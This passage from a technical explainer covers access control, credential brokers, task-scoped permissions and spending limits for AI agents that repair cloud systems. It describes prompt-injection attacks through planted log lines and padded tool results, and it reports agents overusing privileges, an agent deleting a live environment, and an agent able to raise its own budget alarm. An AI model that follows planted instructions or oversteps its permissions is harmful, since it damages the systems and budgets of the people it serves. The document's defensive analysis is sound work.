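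If a request fails the newer check, though, the API server falls back to the older permission, so the new rules restrict nothing until the owner removes that permission.

Impersonation also relies on the program to name the right person. Token exchange requires a token from the user, but the header contains only a name, so an attacker who controls the program can name any user on its list, including an administrator who has made no request. It would be safer for a tool server outside the agent to set the header to the requester the gateway has already identified.

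### Credential brokers

Checking the requester's permissions doesn't help if the agent also holds a powerful credential that works without the check. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) would bar the language model from seeing any credentials. In a reply to this proposal on a standards mailing list, Bu (2026) adds that if a separate component uses the credentials, it can enforce a narrower policy even when a prompt injection has misled the model.

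A credential broker is one such component. It keeps the long-lived keys and gives the agent a short-lived credential for each job. Hartman's design has two parts. The first approves or refuses requests but has no access to keys. The second issues credentials only when it receives a signed approval from the first.

In his example, an agent reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket and messages the on-call team. It requests a separate credential for each step. The AWS credential permits only reading and expires after 60 seconds. The broker also ties credentials to the agent's cryptographic identity, so a thief couldn't use a copy from another computer, as Zenity's researchers did with the credentials they took from AgentCore. The broker plants fake credentials beside the real ones and cuts the agent off if anyone tries to use them.

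An attacker who hijacks the agent during the AWS step might still be able to reach the database, although Hartman argues that they can't because the credential for it doesn't exist yet. The attacker could have the agent request that credential. Querying the database is part of the agent's normal job, so the broker might well approve the request unless something else about it looked unusual.

A broker doesn't necessarily limit the agent to its requester's authority either. Hartman lists checks on the agent's identity, the service, the requested scope, the agent's usual behaviour and the level of risk. To stop the junior developer, the broker would also have to check her permissions.

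Like a tool gateway, a broker is a valuable target. Hartman reports that in March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many model providers, and stole credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. He blames the storage of so many long-lived keys in one place, but a broker may have to store long-lived keys too. Splitting the broker into a part that approves requests and a part that issues credentials keeps the keys from an attacker who takes over the first part, but one who takes over the second could probably issue credentials without approval.

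### Requests from another customer's account

A cloud service that serves many customers can also misuse one customer's permissions on behalf of another. In February 2024, the security instructors Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson reported such a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' accounts for security problems. According to Hartman, the flaw could, under some conditions, expose one customer's security findings to outsiders, and Microsoft rated it critical.

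AWS lets customers guard against this in a role's trust policy. Trend Micro's *Cross-Service Confused Deputy Prevention for AgentCore* recommends two conditions. The first, aws:SourceAccount, lets AgentCore assume the role only for requests from the customer's own account. The second, aws:SourceArn, limits those requests to particular AgentCore resources.

The account condition can't distinguish the junior developer from an administrator, because both work in the same account. The resource condition may help more if it names a single agent, since an interpreter created later should then be unable to use that agent's role. Trend Micro's template uses a wildcard that accepts every AgentCore resource in the account and region, so an owner who wants this protection has to narrow the wildcard.

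### Planted text and alerts without a requester

Limiting the agent to the requester's authority directly addresses one of the three causes of escalation and misuse, the user who asks for too much. It protects much less against planted text. Suppose an administrator asks for a summary of last night's errors, and a visitor has put an instruction in the log to change a network route. The administrator and the agent are both permitted to change routes, so the tool server allows the change. Under the rule that David C relays, the agent's privileges would drop to the visitor's when it read the log, but under the requester limit they remain the administrator's. An agent that misreads the log without any attacker involved also keeps the administrator's privileges.

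The damage is smaller when the requester has few permissions. If the junior developer had requested the summary, the visitor could at most have read payment logs or restarted the test service. But the people who ask an agent to repair production systems probably have broad permissions themselves, so the limit is weakest for the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. A token scoped to reading logs would have stopped the route change in either case, provided someone set the scope before the agent read the log.

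When a timer or an alert starts the agent, there is no requester whose permissions could limit it. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent in such cases to act on behalf of a system or on its own behalf. The main limit is then the agent's own role, so the organization has to keep that role's permissions narrow, as supporters of confinement recommend.

The shop could instead treat the engineer who set up the alert as the requester. Jones and colleagues provide for a renewable token when the user is no longer present. But the agent might then use her authority months later, perhaps after she had changed jobs, and the log would attribute its actions to her even though she was asleep at the time.

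A third option is for the agent to ask a person for a permission it lacks. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, asks an administrator to lend it a permission for one operation. This requires someone to be available to answer. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also warns that people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

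### A chain of three agents

Suppose an on-call engineer asks a coordinating agent to fix a payment application. The coordinator hands the job to a diagnosis agent, which reads the logs and asks a repair agent to restart the application. If all three agents received the engineer's full authority, an attacker who misled any one of them could use all of that authority. Each agent should therefore receive only the authority that the rest of the job requires.

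| Agent | Authority it receives from the engineer | Its own permissions | What it can do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Update the ticket, read payment logs, restart payments, restore routes | Update tickets | Update the ticket |
| Diagnosis | Read payment logs, restart payments, restore routes | Read all logs | Read payment logs |
| Repair | Restart payments | Restart any service, restore routes | Restart payments |

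The diagnosis agent holds authority that it can't use itself, but it needs that authority so it can pass it on. A stricter rule that allowed only actions permitted to the engineer and to each of the three agents would allow nothing, because the agents share no permissions.

Token exchange reduces authority only if the authorization server refuses to issue a token broader than the one it receives. Jones and colleagues say that services should consider the current agent and treat earlier ones as "informational only". If the server mistakenly gave the repair agent all the engineer's authority, the payment service would not check whether that exceeded the diagnosis agent's authority. NIST points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to help reduce authority at each step.

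Names can disappear along the same chain. If one agent calls the next under its own service account, the engineer's name is lost. If an agent exchanges the engineer's token without adding one for itself, the new token names only the engineer. If a tool server makes the repair through Kubernetes impersonation, the audit record names the tool server and the engineer but none of the three agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) also notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types, so one service may be unable to interpret another service's record.

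Even a complete record wouldn't show why an agent acted. If a visitor's log line misled the diagnosis agent, the tokens would identify the engineer and the agents but not the visitor. An investigator would need a record of data flows, such as SEAgent's, to find how the log line affected the decision.

### Standards and products in late 2026

Token exchange is an established standard, but guidance on using it for agents is still being developed. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published NIST's questions on the subject in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, how to trace an action back to a human's authorization, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. They also suggested three use cases for a demonstration project, one of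 which is automated deployment pipelines.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), summarises the comments and still invites more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence; the February paper used "AI" instead.) NIST has yet to produce the practical guide it intends as the project's main result.

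The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further. Its six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies. They require exactly one identifier for each agent, and they want services to use the identity of the user or system behind a request in both access decisions and audit records. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the proposal's status page. The proposal is not yet a standard, and Hartman counts more than 20 other individual submissions to the IETF on agent identity and authorization, so companies that build products now may have to change them later.

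AWS, Microsoft and Google already give programs on their managed Kubernetes services their own cloud identities. Podala Narasimha lists three ways they do this: EKS Pod Identity, Microsoft Entra Workload ID and Workload Identity Federation for GKE. All three replace stored keys with short-lived credentials and let the provider's logs show which program acted. These identities don't by themselves show which employee asked the program to act, so the company has to pass that information on separately.

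### An identity of its own or the user's

Letting an agent use its user's identity is the easier choice. The company's services already check each employee's permissions, so they can apply the same limits to the agent without any changes. Many developers run coding agents this way, under their own accounts on their own machines.

The drawback of borrowing the user's credentials is that a service can't tell the agent from the user. The log in John's case listed only the agent, but with borrowed credentials it lists only the employee, who may be blamed for something the agent chose to do. The agent also gets all of the employee's permissions, which for an administrator are far more than most tasks need. NIST's specialists therefore want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The company can then restrict or revoke the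 agent without affecting the employee. Without the tie to the user, though, the agent's separate identity is another shared service account.

A token that names both the requester and the agent avoids most of this dispute, and Podala Narasimha, NIST, and Kasselman and colleagues all favour some form of it. For older services that accept only one identity, the safer choice is usually the identity with fewer permissions. That means using the junior developer's identity for her request, with the gateway recording which agent made the call, and the agent's identity for an administrator's request.

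The Decentralized Identity Foundation proposes that services check for proof that a request is authorized, rather than check who is making it. Like Hardy's capabilities, this attaches the permission to the request, and the foundation wants these permissions to work even between organizations that don't trust each other. That would suit a chain in which the shop's agent calls another company's agent, whose systems have no record of the shop's employees. The shop would still have to decide how much authority to send with each request.

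## Can a task's permissions be fixed before it runs?

A narrow role, a tool gateway, an information-flow rule and a scoped token all require someone to decide what the task needs. That can be hard to do before the task runs. An engineer who tells the shop's repair agent to fix checkout hasn't said whether to restart a service, restore an old release or change a network route, and she may have asked the agent because she doesn't know. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent can't fix checkout, but any it doesn't need may be misused by an attacker who plants instructions in a log the agent reads.

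Specialists disagree about who should decide a task's permissions and when. An administrator could set them in advance, a program could set them when the request arrives, a service could issue them as the agent works, or a person could approve particular steps.

### Roles written by hand

Companies usually write permissions for a kind of work rather than for one task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that nobody could give an employee new permissions for every task, so companies settled for roles. A role for repairing a payment application has to cover restarts, rollbacks and route changes, although most repairs need only one of them.

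Administrators also have to make sure that software enforces the limits. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of the instruction files that coding agents load, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. Those rules work only if the model follows them. The paper also cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three limited which tools an agent could see, but none checked the arguments of each call by default, so an agent given a tool to restart the test server might use it on the production server.

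Daniel Vaughan's *Agentic Cloud Engineering* (2026) reports that Sakhinana and Runkana tested stricter controls on 140 cloud tasks. The tasks covered 14 areas, including databases, networks and incident response, and the researchers set up six kinds of failure for each. Their "zero-trust" harness gives each agent its own identity and an explicit list of tools, and a policy program outside the model checks every request. The agent can change its plan and try again up to 20 times within two hours. A run succeeds only if software confirms that the code is valid, the deployment worked and the service is running. Otherwise, it is recorded as a failure.

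| Model | Tasks completed and verified |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without retries or replanning | 12.9% |

The figure in the last row is low partly because the researchers deliberately caused failures. Still, the difference between the last two rows suggests that an agent can revise its plan repeatedly without changing its permissions. An administrator may therefore need to fix only the outer limit of those permissions in advance, not the steps the agent takes.

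The harness blocked every unauthorised request and allowed 139 of 140 authorised ones; the other failed because a role was misconfigured. But to score these requests, the researchers must have decided beforehand what each agent was entitled to do, and no such list exists for an outage with an unknown cause. The two rates also don't show whether any authorised action did harm.

If a repair turns out to need a permission that the agent's handwritten role doesn't include, the agent has to stop until an administrator changes the role. Administrators can avoid these interruptions by making the role broader, but then every later task gets the extra permissions too.

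### Rules generated from the request

Because an agent's task arrives as text, software can read it and write narrower permissions for that task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the user's request and the list of tools, then write rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. An ordinary program checks each call and blocks any that the rules don't allow. For the checkout fault, the first rules might allow the agent only to read the payment logs.

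As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. Let *A(P)* be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P′* the proposed replacement. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, tests whether:

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Progent applies a policy update automatically if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. For example, once the agent knows which server has failed, Progent can narrow a permission to restart any payment server to that one. Any expansion, such as adding permission to change a network route, needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

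The solver can prove that a change expands the task's permissions, but not that the repair needs the expansion. A log entry about a route that is really missing can lead to the same proposal as a stranger's false report that a route is missing. The owner can set Progent to send expansions to a person, refuse them all, or accept them all.

Shi and colleagues tested these settings with GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

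| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with automatic acceptance as without a defence. On a second test, ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of those that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

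On AgentDojo, rules written before the agent started provided most of the protection. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. Incident repair would probably produce more expansions, because few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan. The researchers also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, which probably reduced the number of expansions.

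Progent assumes the user is honest, and it doesn't defend against attacks that use only the permissions the task needs. If the engineer has authorised a rollback, a false diagnosis can still lead the agent to roll back a healthy release.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which predicts an upper limit on a coding agent's permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. Any sub-agents receive permissions within that limit. This prevents planted text from influencing the prediction, but it also means CapScope can't use the evidence in the log. For "fix checkout", CapScope would have to allow all three likely repairs at the start or risk leaving out the right one.

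### The choice of plan

MiniScope sets permissions once the agent has proposed a plan. It accounts for permissions that include others. For example, permission to manage a service might include permission to restart it. It then uses an optimisation program to choose the lowest-weight set of permissions that covers the plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether there is only one best set. One set might let the agent read customer records, and another might let it change the network. Neither includes the other, so the choice depends on the weights someone assigned.

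Even the smallest set of permissions that a plan requires may be more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a different plan might do the job with less access. Suppose the shop's agent can restore a release either through the deployment tool or by logging in to the production machine and replacing the files. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the first plan avoids most of them.

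Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a plan that is good enough for the goal and needs only the permissions it already has. Such a plan satisfies *A(π)* ⊆ *G*, where *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires and *G* is the set the agent currently holds. The agent would request more permissions only if it found no such plan.

Models don't reliably choose the tool with the fewest privileges needed for a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another test, of ten leading models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also found substantial overuse of privileges. The models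 made more errors when requests were incomplete, as engineers' messages often are during an outage.

### Permissions that last for minutes

If nobody can predict what a repair will need, the agent could start with very few permissions and request more as it works. The Model Context Protocol recommends this approach. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent holds no long-lived secret that could leak through logs or other output.

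In the checkout example, the agent would find the missing route and request permission to restore it for, say, five minutes. If the diagnosis changed, the agent would make a different request. Nobody would have to foresee the repair, but the issuing service would need a way to decide whether to grant each request. If the service relied on the agent's explanation, a false log line could lead the agent to give a convincing but wrong one. A short time limit wouldn't help much, since deleting a database may take only seconds.

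Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent first gets limited access to investigate, then looks for an adequate plan within those permissions, and requests any further permissions separately. This should suit incident repair, because diagnosis mostly requires read access. The approver can also consider evidence that didn't exist when the task began.

Permissions granted one at a time can also outlast their purpose. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and maintaining least privilege throughout an agent's work. If the agent drops the route repair after ten seconds, it could still misuse the permission for almost five minutes. To prevent this, the issuing service would have to withdraw the permission when the plan changed rather than wait for it to expire.

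### Work already under way when the plan changes

When an agent changes its plan, old approvals and unfinished requests can remain. Suppose the engineer approves one replacement server, and the agent's request to create it times out. The cloud service may have created the server anyway. Many services can recognise a repeated request by its identifier and avoid carrying it out twice. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after the timeout and request a slightly different server. The service would not recognise this as a repeat, and the shop could pay for two servers.

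Delegation causes a similar problem. If the main agent lets each of two sub-agents create one server, both can stay within their own limits and still create more servers in total than the engineer approved. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it acts. The agent must check and reserve the allowance in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last server. If the outcome of a request is unknown, its share should stay reserved until the service reports what happened.

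*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work showing that one approval can lead to several actions, even if each credential works only once, because the agent may get a fresh credential each time it replans, retries or restarts. To prevent this, the issuer has to count how often the agent has used the approval and keep that count outside the model's context.

Withdrawing a permission can prevent the agent's next action, but it doesn't cancel a request the agent has already sent or retrieve data that has already left. If the engineer calls off a rollback after the deployment service has accepted it, someone has to send that service a request to stop.

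When an engineer changes only part of an instruction, the software can withdraw just the permissions that depended on that part. For example, the shop's agent could lose permission to change routes but keep permission to read logs. The same paper cites a test of this approach with three models on two tasks, in which both safety and task completion improved.

### Review before a change takes effect

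Many companies describe their cloud resources in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to apply those files, a practice called infrastructure as code. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) notes that teams can keep earlier versions of these files and review changes to them. Before it changes anything, Terraform can list what it would create, alter or delete. An agent can therefore propose a repair without having permission to carry it out.

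Software can check whether the proposed file is well formed, matches the cloud provider's current format, refers correctly to other resources and follows company policy. A person can then focus on whether the change makes sense. If the agent changes its plan, it submits a new file for review. The cloud account may also change between approval and execution, so the system must confirm that the change it is about to make is still the one approved.

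People who receive frequent approval requests may start approving them without checking. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that they failed to check, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Researchers could test this by mixing known harmful requests with ordinary ones and measuring how many of each people approve.

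A classifier can reduce the number of permission prompts by making some decisions itself. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic's version missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic had selected these cases for the test, so the figure doesn't show how often the classifier misses such actions in ordinary use.

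Zhou and Zhang would instead reuse an approval while its conditions still hold and group related operations into one clearly limited request. People could then focus on new permissions and unclear cases. Grouping might also help a reviewer notice when harmless steps combine into a leak, as they did in Novee's tests.

### Two outages at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without human intervention, and a 13-hour outage followed. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* includes accounts from current employees and other people familiar with the events, along with Amazon's reply. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* gives more detail on Amazon's explanation.

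| | Employees and others familiar with the events | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| December outage | Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment of a system that shows customers their costs | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, including permission to deploy without further approval |
| Part played by AI | It was the second outage in recent months to involve an AI tool; the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer | "It was a coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
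| Wider lesson | The outages were small but "entirely foreseeable" | Any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |

The two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible, since the role may have allowed the deletion and the agent may have chosen it. Amazon is right that another tool with the same role could have deleted the environment. The agent's judgement also matters, because an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair.

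Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory and gave staff more training in its AI tools. A reviewer would have had a good chance of stopping this change, because deleting a live environment stands out in a list of proposed changes. A role that prohibited the deletion would have stopped it without a reviewer. It is harder to say whether rules generated from the request would have helped, because neither article describes what the engineer asked Kiro to do.

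### A test of refusals and harm together

The existing results are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues measured attacks and useful work, but in simulated tasks that rarely required a new plan. Sakhinana and Runkana used cloud tasks, but their permission scores don't count harm from authorised actions. *InfraBench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each of 12 infrastructure tasks, each time in a fresh environment, and lowers their scores for damage such as a broken network route. Twelve tasks are too few to represent the range of repairs a cloud team handles.

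*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging permission systems by the attacks they stop, how often they wrongly refuse an action, how much they burden users and how much delay they add. Zhou and Zhang propose giving each test task explicit permissions and a separate set of rules for checking the agent's effects, so several different plans could count as correct. They also propose withdrawing permissions during a run, making requests time out, and recording dangerous permissions that the agent held but didn't use.

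Researchers could compare handwritten roles, generated rules, short-lived permissions and human approval on a shared set of real cloud tasks, using the same faults for each and including some with misleading logs. For each approach, they would count the legitimate actions it refused and the harmful ones it permitted. They would need both counts, because a system that refused everything would permit no harm but would also block every repair.

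The test should include faults that the people who wrote the permissions hadn't seen. If permissions fixed in advance let the agent repair most of those faults and allowed little harm, companies would have good reason to use them. If fixed permissions had to allow much more harm to avoid blocking legitimate actions, companies would need to grant some permissions during the work, and the quality of each approval would matter more.

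## Should a spending limit stop the work or only raise an alarm?

Even permissions that allow only the actions a repair needs don't limit what the repair costs. The owner therefore needs separate spending limits, and has to decide whether the software should stop the work when the agent reaches one or warn someone and let the work continue.

Some agent frameworks neither stop the work nor raise an alarm when an agent exceeds its spending limit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran a budget, each supported by a quote from a user or maintainer. It also lists 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged and 14 requests for missing budget features. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the catalogue shows that they recur across independent projects but cannot show how common they are.

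### Limits from the agent outwards

An owner can set limits at six places between the agent's own loop and the company's bill.

| Limit | Who enforces it | When it takes effect | How an agent could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns and tool calls | The harness or the tool gateway | Before the next turn or call | By editing the harness's settings, or starting sub-agents with fresh counts |
| Token budget | The harness | Before the next model call | The same |
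| Size of tool results | The harness or the gateway | Before the model reads the result | By editing the settings |
| Quota at the model provider | The provider | At the next call, or within minutes for a cap on spending | With permission to manage the quota |
| Rules on machine type, number and region | The cloud provider | Before a machine starts | With permission to change the rules or request a higher quota |
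| Account budget | The provider's billing system | Hours to about two days later | With permission to edit budgets |

A cap on turns is the simplest limit, but it controls cost poorly because later turns cost more than early ones. Podala Narasimha would add separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, money and the number of changes an agent makes in a given period.

A token budget works best if the harness reserves the money before each call. The harness can calculate the most a call could cost by counting the input tokens and capping the output tokens. If the remaining budget doesn't cover that amount, the harness doesn't make the call. Otherwise it reserves the amount and afterward returns what the call didn't use. At the prices in the earlier loop example, a call that reads 103,000 tokens and may write up to 4,000 needs a reservation of about 49 cents.

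Reservations, like the shared record that Zhou and Zhang recommend, keep two agents from spending the same last dollar. Khan proposes using affine types, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program use a value at most once. With affine types, a program could not spend the same allowance on two calls.

Sub-agents need a similar rule. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require that the budgets an agent hands out stay within its own. If it has *B* left and gives its sub-agents *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, then:

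*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*

No delegation broke this rule in the tests. In workflows that repeat a step until the result is good enough, the contracts cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525, which makes the bill much easier to predict.

These inner limits cover only the company's own agents. The thief who spent METR's credits called the model directly, so only a limit at the provider could have stopped the spending. Rules on machines also act early, because the cloud provider checks them before starting anything. A rule that allowed only small machines would have blocked the five large ones in the DN42 case, but it wouldn't limit how long a permitted machine runs or how much data it sends out. The account budget covers all of these charges, but it is the slowest of the six limits.

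### Tool results that go on costing money

The harness resends the history with each call, so the owner pays for a tool result again at every later call. Storing the conversation with the provider doesn't avoid the charge, because the model still has to process it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that letting a tool run and keeping its result in the context should be separate decisions, and that the harness should make the second.

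In one set of tests, a malicious tool server padded its results and encouraged the agent to call again, while the harness kept everything. The tests covered 243 runs with six families of models, including ordinary runs for comparison. In one session, the agent read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as its first call had contained. The multiplier is this large partly because the attacks started from a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents.

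The researchers then compared three ways for the harness to handle earlier results: keeping them in full, deleting them and leaving a marker, or replacing them with a short factual summary, which ordinary software produced without another model call. They measured cost on 12 tasks in which later results repeated the earlier facts, and completion on 12 tasks in which the agent needed something from each earlier result.

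| Earlier tool results | Cost saved, Groq | Cost saved, Mistral | Tasks completed, Groq | Tasks completed, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | – | – | At least 10 of 12 | At least 10 of 12 |
| Summarised | 17% | 23% | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Deleted | 18% | 26% | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Summaries therefore saved almost as much as deletion and caused few task failures, if any. The test made summarising fairly easy, though, because each result contained one distinct record that the task required. In a real log, the software may be unable to identify the line that matters until the agent has found the fault. The tasks were also tiny, and the median saving was about a hundredth of a cent.

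A summary doesn't limit how many more calls the agent makes, so Zhang and colleagues added four checks before each call. They tried three levels of strictness, and the middle one worked as follows.

| Check | When it stops the session |
|---|---|
| Total size | The model's input exceeds 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 over the session |
| Growth | The input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the first call's input |
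| Repetition | The agent uses tools more than 5 turns in a row, 3 times in one turn or 15 times in total |
| Cost | The session has cost more than $0.10 |

When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the checks stopped all of them at every level. The growth check stopped most of them, usually by the second turn, and it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also wrote seven sequences to test the different checks, most of them designed to keep growth low. The most expensive cost 10.5 cents before a check stopped it. It went over the limit because the cost check counts money already spent instead of reserving it in advance.

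The checks were much less suited to long, legitimate work. The limit on consecutive turns stopped all 60 workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers tied that limit to growth in the history, it stopped none of them, but the ten-cent limit still stopped seven.

The next experiment tested a budget that rose from $0.10 to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached set milestones. The harness verified each milestone, so neither the model nor a tool could get more money by claiming progress. With Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 of 24 workflows under this budget and 13 under a fixed $0.10 limit. The fixed limit cut off nine workflows before they finished, and the growing budget cut off none. The average session cost 11.3 cents with the growing budget and 9.9 cents with the fixed limit. But each completed workflow cost about 12 cents with the growing budget and 18 cents with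 the fixed limit, because less money went to unfinished work.

This is useful evidence against a tight fixed cap, but it doesn't show that tying money to progress caused the improvement. The growing budget also allowed up to 60% more spending, and the researchers didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16. Run order mattered too, since the agent with the fixed limit completed 4 of 12 workflows when that version ran first, and 9 of 12 when it ran second and could use text the provider had already cached. Zhang and colleagues have not released their code or data, so others can't yet check the results.

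They also searched 3,830 public repositories of tool servers and connection software and found a visible limit of any of the four kinds in only 71. This result provides little evidence about harnesses, where they think the limits belong.

### How late the bill arrives

Limits inside the harness act between one call and the next. Cloud budgets depend on billing data, which arrives much later.

AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. On Azure, cost data usually appears within 8 to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets. Azure compares this data with the budget every 24 hours and normally sends any email within an hour of the comparison. On Google Cloud, actual costs take about a day to appear, and sometimes longer, according to *Manage spend cap budgets*.

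Suppose the shop's agent starts 20 machines at $5 an hour each. If the shop has already used up its budget, the loss before an alarm can sound is the hourly spending *r* multiplied by the delay *d*:

loss = *r* × *d*

| Budget | Delay | Loss at $100 an hour | What it can do at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 12 hours | $1,200 | Notify; block new resources or stop chosen machines if the owner has set this up |
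| Azure | Up to 49 hours | $4,900 | Notify; start automation that the owner has written |
| Google Cloud, ordinary budget | 24 hours or more | $2,400 or more | Notify; start automation that the owner has written |
| Google Cloud, spend cap | 5 minutes, for example | $8 | Pause one service in one project |

The full loss is usually higher, because any money left in the budget delays the alarm further and the machines keep running until someone responds. If the AWS alarm arrives at two in the morning and an engineer reads it at nine, the loss rises from $1,200 to $1,900. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour would probably have finished before any of the slower alarms sounded.

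Google introduced its spend caps as a public preview in July 2026. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes because Google estimates the cost from list prices instead of waiting for the final bill. The caps cover only four services, including the Gemini API and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. They would not have stopped the shop's 20 machines, since running machines and storage continue to add charges. Requests already in progress also finish, and the customer pays for any overspending before the cap takes effect.

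On AWS, the owner can set a budget to trigger an action automatically or after approval. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes actions that apply a policy or target particular machines and databases. A policy that forbids new resources leaves existing machines running. Stopping a machine may not help either, because AWS's automatic scaling restarts or replaces machines in a scaling group unless a second action removes the permissions that automatic scaling uses. AWS (2020) adds that policy actions reset at the start of each budget period, but actions on running machines do not.

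An Azure budget does not stop spending by itself. It also offers weak protection against an agent with broad permissions. Anyone with Azure's Contributor role can change the amount of a budget that someone else created, so an agent with that role could raise the threshold at which its own spending triggers an alarm.

The most drastic stop is to turn off billing for a whole project. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* shows how to write a small program that does this when a budget notification arrives. Turning off billing stops every Google Cloud service in the project, and the notification may come too late to prevent overspending.

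### The case for a hard stop

A hard stop limits the loss even if everyone is asleep, whereas an alarm works only if the right person sees it and knows what it means. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, who writes that "Security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards" and that finance staff rarely review how agents work. AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per threshold in each budget period. If someone attributes the alert to a busy week and dismisses it, AWS won't repeat it when the spending doubles.

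Alarms are better suited to slow overruns. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed project over about five months, or roughly $500 an hour. An alarm that sounded 12 hours late would have cost Amazon about $6,000, a tiny part of the total, so the billing delay mattered far less than whether anyone was monitoring the spending.

### The case for an alarm

A repair often makes things worse at first. The shop's agent may take a faulty server out of service, start a replacement and then move customers to it. If the agent's budget runs out after the first step, checkout has less capacity than before the repair began. If it runs out after the second, the replacement may also keep running at the shop's expense, with no agent left to use it or turn it off.

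A hard stop also lets attackers shut down a service by using up its budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack on a limited budget leads to lost service instead of an unlimited bill. Suppose the shop's public agent has $50 a day, and a ten-turn conversation costs 66 cents, as in the earlier example. An attacker needs 76 such conversations to stop the agent until the next day. If the repair agent draws on the same budget, the attacker can disable it first and then cause an outage that it would have repaired.

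A spending limit can do more damage when it covers more than one program. Google's cap on Cloud Run pauses that service for the whole project. If the shop's website and agent both run there, an attacker who drives up the agent's costs could take the website offline until the next month, unless someone lifts the cap. Lifting it is also risky, because Google Cloud doesn't apply the cap again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. An engineer who lifts it at night to finish a repair may leave the project with no cap for the rest of the month.

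### Stopping some of the work

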